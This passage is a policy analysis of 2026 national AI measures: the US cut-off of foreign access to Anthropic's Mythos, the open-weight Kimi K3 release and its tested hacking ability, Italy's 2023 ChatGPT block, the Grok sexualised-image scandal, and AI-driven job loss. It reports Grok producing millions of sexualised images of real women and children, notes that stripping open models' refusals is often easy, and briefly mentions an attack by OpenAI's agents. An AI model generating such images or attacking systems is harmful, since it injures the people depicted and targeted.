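Defenders lost little when Fable 5 was suspended, because it routed their security questions to Opus 4.8 anyway. British hospitals, companies and researchers lost a good general assistant, as the member of parliament Al Carns complained in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). Mythos was the tool that mattered for defence, and Anthropic had just begun to share it more widely, adding about 150 organisations in 15 countries to Glasswing on 2 June.

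They included Samsung Electronics, the chipmaker SK Hynix and KISA, South Korea's internet security agency. Herald Business reports that the Korean members had gained access to Mythos barely ten days before the order. Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation* confirms that the order halted their part in the programme.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that Anthropic was about to give the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos. After the order, Anthropic withdrew the invitation before ENISA had started using the model. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists NATO among the organisations that lost access, but the same passage counts ENISA as an existing user, so the claim about NATO is less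 certain than the Korean one. The article also reports that Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance".

American defenders fared better. The Next Web reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos kept the older Mythos Preview, but that it was unclear how Anthropic decided who could keep it. On 30 June, approved American organisations already had Mythos 5 back, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its foreign partners.

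Most of the original partners each found hundreds of serious flaws in their first month. If the Korean members were finding them at a similar rate, the 18-day interruption delayed the discovery of roughly a hundred or more flaws at each organisation. This would have mattered little to an established member, which already had more flaws than it could repair, but a new member had no such backlog, so its engineers lost useful time.

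Some of that loss fell on Americans, because a flaw Samsung doesn't find in June stays in phones Americans carry. The German Marshall Fund reports that within a week, more than 100 senior cyber experts from the United States and allied countries asked the government to lift the restrictions.

The order also affected bargaining power (part of B in the formula), though differently from a halt in development. By cutting off its allies, the United States showed how much they depended on it. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that such control might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to rely less on American AI later. French politicians immediately called for more support for Mistral, the EU's strongest AI developer. If they succeed, foreign developers will be able to replace more of what a future American suspension cuts off.

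### What a head start is worth

A head start helps if defenders can repair flaws before attackers find them. Mythos Preview made finding flaws fast, but people still have to confirm each one, report it, write a repair and persuade users to install it. The software industry usually gives developers 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, so a 23-day head start covers about a quarter of that time.

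In another invented example, important software contains 10,000 serious flaws that a new model can find. The first repairs reach users after six weeks, and defenders then complete 200 a week. Attackers can find every remaining flaw as soon as they get a comparable model.

| Lag before attackers have a comparable model | Flaws repaired by then, at 200 a week | At 400 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 23 days | None | None |
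| 3 months | 14% | 28% |
| 6 months | 40% | 80% |
| 12 months | 92% | All |

A very short lag before rivals catch up gives no protection here, because it ends before the first repair arrives. With a six-month lag, doubling the number of repairs helps almost as much as adding another six months. Paying more people to maintain open-source software may therefore be a cheaper way to protect the public than withholding a model for longer, particularly since a developer that withholds a model, as Anthropic did again in November, can't control when its rivals catch up.

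The example understates the value of a short head start, because defenders can repair the most dangerous flaws first and attackers also need time to find flaws and build attacks. A head start also lasts longer than the time until a rival's release. Defenders kept some of their advantage after GPT-5.5 came out because OpenAI had put safeguards on the public version. They lose that advantage when attackers can get a comparable model without working safeguards, for instance by stealing one or downloading open weights.

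When AI progresses faster, the same technical lead gives defenders less time. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. A follower that can handle tasks half as long as the leader's is eight months behind at the slower pace and 4.7 months behind at the faster one. In the example, with 200 repairs a week, defenders would fix 57 per cent of the flaws in eight months but only 29 per cent in 4.7 months. To fix 57 per cent in the shorter period, they would have to make repairs about twice as fast.

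## Kimi K3 and the spread of capabilities through open weights

The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July for anyone to download, alter and host, according to WAM's *China's Moonshot releases breakthrough AI model for free download* (2026). Nobody can switch off Kimi K3 now, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in one evening because its customers never had the weights. A country that had never trained a frontier model could have something close to one within hours of the release, whether or not its government wanted it there.

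### What Moonshot published

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them at a time, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that it ranked fourth in the world on Artificial Analysis's general index, a little behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot also published software for running K3 efficiently and for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

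K3 is much further behind at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On the simulated company network that AISI had used to test Mythos Preview, K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and finished the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts. In another test, on 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

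Still, the second-best model AISI had tested by early April completed slightly fewer than 17 steps. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and the two institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gives it access.

### How K3 reaches a country that did not build it

Someone in Portugal, which has no frontier developer, can download K3's weights from Hugging Face. At four bits per parameter, a common compressed format, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, so they fit on one hard drive and download in about three hours over a one-gigabit connection. Dell also lists the model on its own portal. An account with no connection to Moonshot AI has posted the company's description of the model, though this doesn't prove that the account also hosts the weights. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can put them online again.

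Running K3 is harder than storing it. The weights alone would fill the memory of about 44 top gaming graphics cards, so few people will run it at home. But a user can rent bigger machines by the hour or pay a company that hosts open models. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a model may process up to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) in one attempt at the simulated network. At the developers' list prices, processing that many costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. K3 is larger and may well cost more.

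These prices are falling quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of five to ten each year. If that continues, a $46 attempt will cost between $5 and $9 a year later. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that developers often tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

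Anyone with the weights can fine-tune K3 (train it further on their own data). A hospital in Lisbon could adapt it to Portuguese medical records, and a fraud gang could adapt it to phone scams. Users can also remove a model's refusals of harmful requests, which AISI describes as often easy, though they don't always need to. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused to build working attacks on software when the request gave no sign of bad intent. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did.

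Once a user runs an open-weight model outside the developer's service, the developer can neither see what the user does nor stop it. When Anthropic or OpenAI finds a criminal among its customers, it can close the account and improve its filters. Moonshot can do this only on its own service. Other companies that host K3 can also cut off a customer, but the customer can switch to another host or run K3 on a private machine that no company monitors.

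### Why a national ban would not bring the weights back

Portugal could order websites to block downloads of K3 and forbid companies to use it. Law-abiding companies would comply, which would protect their customers from any mistakes K3 might have made. But residents could still download the file through a foreign server or bring it into the country on a drive, and they could then make thousands of copies. Inspectors are very unlikely to find a model that runs on a private computer without an internet connection. Criminals who target Portugal can also run K3 from abroad, where the ban doesn't apply.

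The White House considered banning Chinese open models in the summer of 2026, according to Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. Amodei argued that stopping American businesses from using them would not address the risk, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses" (quoted in the newsletter The AI Daily Brief). He proposed enforcing export controls more strictly, cracking down on large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Tests can prevent harm only if they happen before a model is released, and the United States has no direct way to impose them on a company in Beijing.

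Moonshot couldn't undo the release either. It could delete its own page and publish a safer version, but people who preferred the old one would keep it. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress that summer, would require large developers to be able to shut down their models. Zvi points out that it exempts open-weight models, since nobody can build a kill switch for them.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that criminals use a model to do $10 million of damage a month. If the model is closed and its developer stops them after two months, the damage totals $20 million. If it is open, the developer cannot withdraw it, and the damage continues until potential victims improve their defences. If that takes two years, the damage totals $240 million.

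### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models lagged behind the best models in general ability on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months. This method favours open models because it counts them as level whenever the difference could plausibly be chance. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months.

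CAISI statistically estimates an AI model's ability from which tasks it solves and how hard they are, then finds the American model with the most similar result. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. AISI compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a separate estimate for hacking from October 2026.

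| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Digital Watch, citing CAISI | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
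| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

It's unclear whether open models are catching up. AISI found that they lagged by 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so by its measure the gap has since narrowed. Epoch AI's estimate of the gap in general ability has widened slightly.

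Amodei's estimate that Chinese companies are 6 to 12 months behind is an informed judgement, not a measurement, and it covers their closed models too. Most of the measured lags are near the bottom of his range or below it. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a four-month lag means that the leader can handle tasks about twice as long as the follower can, a six-month lag about three times as long, and a 12-month lag about ten times as long.

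The ratio is smaller for hacking, where time horizons have grown more slowly than those METR measures. Lyptus Research tested models on 291 hacking tasks and found that open models were about 5.7 months behind the best closed ones, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Time horizons have also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the open models could handle tasks about half as long.

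### Why benchmarks can mislead in both directions

Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, which makes it look closer to the frontier than it is. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions. Similarly, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a secret CAISI programming test.

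Tests that are too easy also understate the gap between open and closed models. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8 per cent on questions from a student mathematics contest, and GPT-5.5 scored 98.7 per cent. But when CAISI had them rewrite programs in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. Closed developers also do not release some of their strongest models, so open models are further behind the frontier than comparisons with public models show.

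The tests also understate what open models could do in an attacker's hands. AISI did not try to get the models' best performance, but a determined criminal would. Open models' low price also allows many more attempts. One run on the simulated network costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, which would pay for 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Repeating an attack helps a model that succeeds occasionally, as K3 did, but not one that lacks a necessary skill.

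To measure the American models' maximum capabilities, the testers switched off some safeguards that ordinary customers can't. A criminal has to choose between a stronger model that often refuses and a weaker one that doesn't, and may well prefer the weaker one. In practice, then, the open model may be less than four months behind, or even ahead.

### The harm on record

The best-documented harm from open-weight models is AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such material, found 20,254 AI-generated images that users had posted to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts assessed about 11,000 of them and judged 2,978 criminal. Offenders could make such images with freely available generators on their own computers, where nobody could detect them.

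There are far fewer documented cases involving open language models. In one clear case, Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported an attack on government bodies in July 2025. The malware used Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write commands for collecting information and documents from infected computers. The team linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to the Russian hacking group APT28. The malware reached Qwen through Hugging Face's online service, so Hugging Face could have cut off its access.

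Misuse of closed models is better documented than misuse of open ones. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in late 2025, in which the attackers had Claude do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic could estimate that share because the attackers were using its service. If they had run an open model on their own machines, nobody outside the group would have had the logs, and the victims would probably not have known which model was involved. The shortage of known cases of open-model misuse is therefore only weak evidence that open models have done little harm. Cases may also be scarce because open models were not very good until recently. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that K3 and GLM-5.3 can do much of the coding and agent work that customers buy from Anthropic, and that nobody did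 economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in 2025.

### Whether open release makes a pause useless

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give the lead to China, where open-weight models are putting advanced capabilities beyond the control of any company or government. If Chinese developers keep publishing model weights, whatever a company or country declines to build during a pause will be free to download some months later, with safeguards that anyone can remove.

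The spread of capabilities through open weights is a good reason not to expect a pause to stop misuse. Kimi K3 does the same harm in Portugal whether or not Anthropic trains its next model. But a pause by Anthropic could still be useful, because open release has little effect on the accidents that the pause prevents.

A pause by an open-weight developer would prevent more misuse if nobody replaced its model. If Moonshot had decided in July not to publish K3, the strongest open model for hacking would still have been GLM-5.2, which completed an average of 11 steps on the simulated network, compared with 17 for K3. But GLM-5.3 was out by 21 August, and in October Epoch AI ranked it first among open-weight models for hacking. Withholding K3 would therefore have protected people from this level of hacking skill for less than four weeks.

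Less pessimistic observers emphasise the lag, which AISI calls preparation time because defenders can use the best closed models first. In the earlier invented example of 10,000 flaws and 200 repairs a week, defenders could repair 23 per cent of the flaws during a four-month lag and 49 per cent during a seven-month lag, which is much better than having no lag.

The fixes have to reach users quickly, though, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

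A pause at the frontier would also use up the lead that gives defenders this time, which weakens the lag as an argument for pausing. If every closed developer stopped for six months and open developers kept their pace, a six-month lag would disappear, unless Chinese developers rely so heavily on American models that they would slow down too, as mtslive suggests in *America First*. If only one closed developer stops, defenders can use its competitors' models and keep most of their preparation time. The lag is therefore a better argument for delaying a finished model's release while defenders use it than for not building one.

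The cost of hardware gives some extra protection, mostly against amateurs. K3 can't run on a teenager's gaming computer, though a criminal group can rent the hardware it needs. Running 1,200 copies of GLM-5.2, about the number of OpenAI agents that shared a message board, with 100 million tokens each would cost about $55,000. A gang expecting a $1 million ransom could afford that. The cost would deter small-time fraudsters and limit how many attacks a larger group could run at once, but if prices keep falling at recent rates, it would drop to between $5,500 and $11,000 within a year.

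### Open weights as protection

People endangered by open models can also use them to defend themselves. After commercial models refused to help, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The American technology company Cisco has also released open-weight models that look for flaws in code.

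Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, thinks this argument is overstated and that the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities. He points out that hospitals can't change their tactics in a week, as ransomware gangs can. Both men could be right about different victims. Hugging Face had engineers who could set up a large model during an emergency, but most hospitals don't, so a free model helps their attackers more than it helps them unless a security company or government agency runs it for them.

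Open weights are especially valuable to small countries. When the United States cut off foreign access to Mythos 5 in June, South Korea's internet security agency was among the users that lost it. No government can take K3 away from an agency that has its own copy. AISI also notes that users can run an open model without sending data to the developer, which matters to agencies that handle secret information. It adds that researchers need the weights for some kinds of safety work.

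Such a country would still depend on others for the next version. Chinese models account for 41 per cent of all downloads of open models, according to a Chinese state media report carried in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (*Китайските модели с отворен код се интегрират дълбоко в реалната икономика*). If Moonshot and Z.ai stopped publishing new models, agencies could keep the ones they had, but those would become less useful as attackers found better ones.

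With open weights available, a country that paused its own development would lose less protection (B in the formula), because its defenders could download a model only a few months behind the best. But replacement would also increase, because its criminals could download the same model. A country with a strong cyber agency and few vulnerable hospitals might gain more than it lost, but one with old systems and nobody to repair them probably wouldn't.

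## Blocking foreign AI products: Italy in 2023, Indonesia and Malaysia in 2026

A chatbot that runs only on its developer's machines is easier for a country to block than a downloadable model like K3, because the developer or local internet providers can cut off access. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, got access to ChatGPT cut off in spring 2023. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, in January 2026. None of the three countries had built the chatbot it objected to, so each could only restrict its use.

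### Why ChatGPT left Italy for four weeks

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), OpenAI confirmed that the bug could also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their credit card numbers. On 30 March the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

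Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, list four grounds for the order. OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data, and it had no proper legal basis for training models on it. ChatGPT's statements about people were sometimes false. OpenAI also did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13.

OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then set nine conditions, and OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April for the order to be suspended. ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

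| What the Garante demanded | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Explain how it trains models on personal data | Published a policy and linked to it on the sign-up page |
| Let people object to this use of their data | Added a form for European users |
| Correct false statements about people, or delete the data if it can't | Accepted requests, but was still researching how to make corrections |
| Ask users their age and keep minors out | Refused accounts to under-13s and asked teenagers to confirm that a parent had agreed |
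| Plan real age checks | Chose an outside company, Yoti, in September |
| Agree on a publicity campaign with the Garante | Placed newspaper notices without agreement, and the Garante objected |

Most of these changes required little of OpenAI. A ten-year-old could get past the first age check by typing an earlier year of birth, and ChatGPT could still make false statements about people. But the changes also reached users outside Italy. The Garante said that OpenAI had given more information to Europeans in general and, in some cases, to people outside Europe, according to ANSA (2023). French users therefore got a way to object even though France had not blocked ChatGPT.

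During its four weeks, the block mainly stopped OpenAI from collecting new conversations from Italians and kept some children from using ChatGPT. It did not remove Italians' data from models OpenAI had already trained. People in other countries could also still read any false claims ChatGPT made about Italians, such as that a man in Bologna was a criminal.

### What the block did to Italian programmers

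Only Italians lost access, and with almost no warning, so economists could compare them with people in neighbouring countries. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in Italy, Austria and France. They counted releases, finished versions of a program that others can install. In the first two working days of the block, Italians' chance of publishing a release fell by about half compared with users in the other two countries, then recovered. The drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation.

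The fall of half was small in absolute terms. About 2.4 per cent of the roughly 960 Italians with an organisation in the sample published a release on a given day, so halving that rate cut the number publishing from about 23 a day to about 12. Broader measures of their output did not change significantly.

Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and used data from four working days before and after the block began. They found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of output, although Italians resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced programmers became about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the block. They may have been wasting time on ChatGPT's faulty code before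 then, or ChatGPT may have been distracting them.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period and found clearer harm. It followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for the eight weeks before the block, the four weeks of the block and the four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT cut the Italians' output by 6.4 per cent and their use of new programming languages by 8.4 per cent. When access returned, they reviewed and discussed other people's work 9.6 per cent more. Beginners' output depended on ChatGPT the most, which is the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

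The longer study is probably a better guide to the effect of a month's block, because four days is a short time in a software project. If the 6.4 per cent figure holds for Italian programmers in general, each lost about 1.3 working days. That estimate is for blocking one product in 2023, when programmers in Italy could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code. Blocking every AI coding tool in 2026 would cause far greater losses, because AI now writes much of the code.

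Some Italians got around the block. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day of the block. They were 52 percentage points higher than Kreitmeir and Raschky would otherwise have expected, on a scale where 100 per cent is normally the busiest day of the period. The increase faded over the next three days. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9 per cent that week.

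These figures show that people tried to regain access to ChatGPT, but not how many succeeded. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many employers forbid such tools on work computers, and Bonabi and colleagues concluded that circumvention was too limited to affect their results much. If nearly everyone had regained access, output should not have stayed lower for a month. The block seems to have stopped many casual users but fewer determined ones.

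### The fine that a court annulled

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 over the same affair, but the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. EU privacy law gives the lead in cross-border cases to the regulator of the country where a company has its main European base. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that base in February 2024, so the court ruled that Italy should have handed the case to Ireland. The court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the rules, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*.

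The four-week block therefore achieved more than the long legal case. But Italy ordered the block when OpenAI had no recognised base in the EU. If the ruling stands, Italy will find it harder to act alone against a company with a recognised EU base.

Early in 2025 the Garante also restricted two Chinese companies that run the DeepSeek chatbot from processing Italian users' data, after people downloaded the app millions of times within days (Garante, 2026). The order covers the companies' own service, not copies of DeepSeek's open-weight models running on other people's machines. Nobody seems to have measured its effects as economists did for ChatGPT.

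### Three million images in 11 days

Grok has an account on X, the social network that xAI owns. In late December 2025, users began asking it to alter photos of real women and children by removing their clothes or putting them in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

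They used one AI model to find images of women in 525,000 of these posts and another to classify those images as sexual or not, then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, produced a higher estimate because it also counted men and children. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. Using AI-assisted analysis, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That implies about three million sexualised images in total. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total if the sample is representative. Sampling error alone could put the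 true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

Neither total is a count of victims. The Center's definition included anyone in underwear or swimwear, whether or not they had agreed to the picture, and one person could appear in many images. Grok altered photos of well-known actresses, musicians and influencers, as well as ordinary X users. One woman replied to a picture of herself, "Immediately delete this."

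### What governments did and what xAI changed

Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices to X on 3 January and xAI on 8 January, and found their replies inadequate, according to Fortune (2026). Indonesia restricted access to Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so the next day. According to Ng and Tarigan (2026), *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*, they were the first countries to block it. The Philippines later did the same.

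Britain investigated X instead. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that Ofcom, the online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to respond. Ofcom opened a formal case on 12 January. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to have a site blocked. But the investigation covers the spread of images on X and leaves out xAI, because the law limits what Ofcom can do about images made with a standalone chatbot, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026).

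Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open in October, with no finding on Grok. X had fixed a separate fault that let accounts without a verified age see some pornography.

| Country | Action | How long | What the government got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2023 | Ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data | Four weeks | Privacy notices, a way to object, a weak age check |
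| Indonesia, 2026 | Blocked Grok | About three weeks | A written commitment from X to obey Indonesian law |
| Malaysia, 2026 | Blocked Grok | Nearly two weeks | Extra safeguards, which the regulator said it had confirmed |
| Britain, 2026 | Investigated X without blocking Grok | Over nine months so far | A fix for age checks on pornography |

On 8 January, before any country had blocked Grok, X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. But people who did not pay could still edit photos, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). On 14 January X restricted the feature further and said the account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing.

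Grok then ignored most requests to put women in bikinis, but it still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Later in January, Conger and colleagues found that the restrictions also did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

Several governments were pressing X at the same time, so it is impossible to tell how much the blocks contributed to its changes. X may have acted on 8 January because it had already heard from Malaysia and Britain. It made the second change days after the blocks began and Ofcom opened a formal investigation, while India and the United States were also looking into the images.

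Indonesia restored access to Grok on 1 February on condition that X kept its promises, according to RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026). An official told Marketing-Interactive that the ministry would check compliance and could block Grok again.

### Whether the blocks protected Indonesians and Malaysians

The estimated three million images were all made by 8 January, before the blocks began, so the blocks could only reduce the number made afterwards.

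The blocks also stopped people in Indonesia and Malaysia from using Grok, but the people who needed protection were those in the pictures. A man in London could still use Grok to undress a woman in Kuala Lumpur in a photo from her public profile. Because the governments had blocked Grok but not X itself, her colleagues could see the result if someone posted it there. A domestic block better protects someone targeted by a classmate or former boyfriend in the same country than a celebrity with fans around the world.

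Some users could switch to other tools. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, writes that the problem on X goes much further than Grok, and cites a post that invited readers to see their neighbours without clothes. But the fourteenfold rise in Grok's output suggests that convenience matters a lot. Other tools that undress people in photos had existed for years, and one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted only 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. If people make such images mostly because one public reply is enough, many will stop when they need a VPN or have to search for another app. Replacement by other tools is then well below 1 for casual abuse, though it may be close to 1 for people determined to humiliate someone.

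Suppose, with invented numbers, that people use Grok to make 1,000 sexual images of Malaysians a week, 700 of them inside Malaysia and 300 abroad. If Malaysia blocks Grok and people there still make a quarter of their images through VPNs or other tools, the block prevents 525. If xAI instead adds a filter that stops 80 per cent of such images everywhere, and nobody switches tools, the filter prevents 800, including 240 made abroad. It also keeps working after the block ends and protects people in countries that took no action. Most of a block's value may therefore come from the changes the supplier makes in response.

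### Why a large market gets more

A supplier will usually give in when the change costs it less than losing the customers would. In another invented example, a safeguard would cost a company $10 million a year. The company makes $5 million a year in profit from a small country and $200 million from a large market. It would rather lose the small country than add the safeguard, but it would add the safeguard to keep the large market.

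A small country has more power if others might copy it. If its block makes the large market 5 percentage points more likely to do the same, the company's expected loss rises from $5 million to $15 million, and the safeguard becomes worth adding. Italy was in a similar position in 2023. It was enforcing a law that applies across the EU, so OpenAI had to consider that other European regulators could raise the same objections. In 2026, the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks added to each other's pressure, as did a British investigation in the same week and a later block by the Philippines.

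A country's influence over a company depends more on the revenue the company earns there than on the country's population. Indonesia has far more people than Italy, but it could have less influence if few of them pay for the company's products. Britain's power to fine X a share of its worldwide revenue does little to overcome this limit, because a company can refuse to pay and leave, losing little more than its British business and whatever assets a court can reach.

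Blocking a product also puts far more pressure on the supplier when the country is large, with the same loss of work per person. A block like Italy's sets a programmer back a day or so whether the country has 5 million residents or 500 million.

Even a large market gives a country only limited leverage over a foreign AI company. OpenAI agreed to add forms, notices and a question about age, which cost it little. If Italy had demanded that OpenAI stop training new models, leaving the country would have cost the company much less than complying. Such blocks are therefore unlikely to reduce the risk of an accident in an American laboratory.

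### Stopping development while leaving foreign products open

In all these cases, governments put pressure on foreign companies by controlling access to customers. If Italy had instead forbidden Italian companies to train language models in March 2023, OpenAI would have lost no users and would have had no reason to add an age check or a way for people to object to the use of their data. If Malaysia had stopped its own AI research in January 2026, Grok would have carried on as before. Pausing local development could even have helped the foreign companies by removing possible competitors.

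A country can both pause development and block foreign products, but any concessions will come from the block, not the pause. The pause may make the block harder to sustain, because people who lose a foreign product will have no new domestic one to use instead. Italian programmers who lost ChatGPT still had Copilot, which was also American. A country that depends on American products can withstand a dispute with one supplier, but not with all of them at once. The US government can also cut off its access, as it did to foreign users of Mythos 5 in June 2026.

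## Jobs in countries that do not build frontier AI

A country that builds no frontier AI can still lose jobs to it in three ways. Its employers can buy foreign AI to do work they used to hire people for. Foreign clients can automate work they used to buy from the country. And foreign firms that use AI can undercut domestic firms that don't.

A bookkeeper in Lyon could lose her job to AI in several ways. Her employer might buy an American program that does most of her work, a German client might start processing its own invoices, or an Irish competitor might win her firm's customers by charging half as much. Stopping all AI development in France would not make her job safer, because none of these threats depends on French models.

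A ban on using AI at work would at least stop her employer from replacing her with it. It would do nothing about the German client, and it would help the Irish competitor, because her firm could no longer cut its costs to match.

| How the job disappears | Pause in domestic development | Ban on domestic use |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic employers adopt foreign AI | No direct effect | Prevents it, if the government can enforce the ban |
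| Foreign clients automate what they used to buy | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| Foreign competitors undercut domestic firms | No direct effect | Probably makes it worse |

The jobs most exposed to AI are also hard to protect at the border. Economists at the business school HEC Paris and France's central bank had AI agents rate how well generative AI could perform 16,740 work skills, then scored occupations for exposure from 0 to 100. Accounting clerks scored 99, secretaries 94 and childminders 1, according to Clubic's *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA*. Unlike childminding, accounting can be done in another country and the results sent by email. Language and national tax rules partly protect bookkeepers, though software can be trained to handle both.

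### Fewer first jobs in France

France has Mistral, but the leading models come from the United States and China. In October 2026 the Banque de France and HEC Paris published a study of hiring and departures between January 2019 and March 2026. It combined administrative records with a survey of firms' AI use, according to ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026*.

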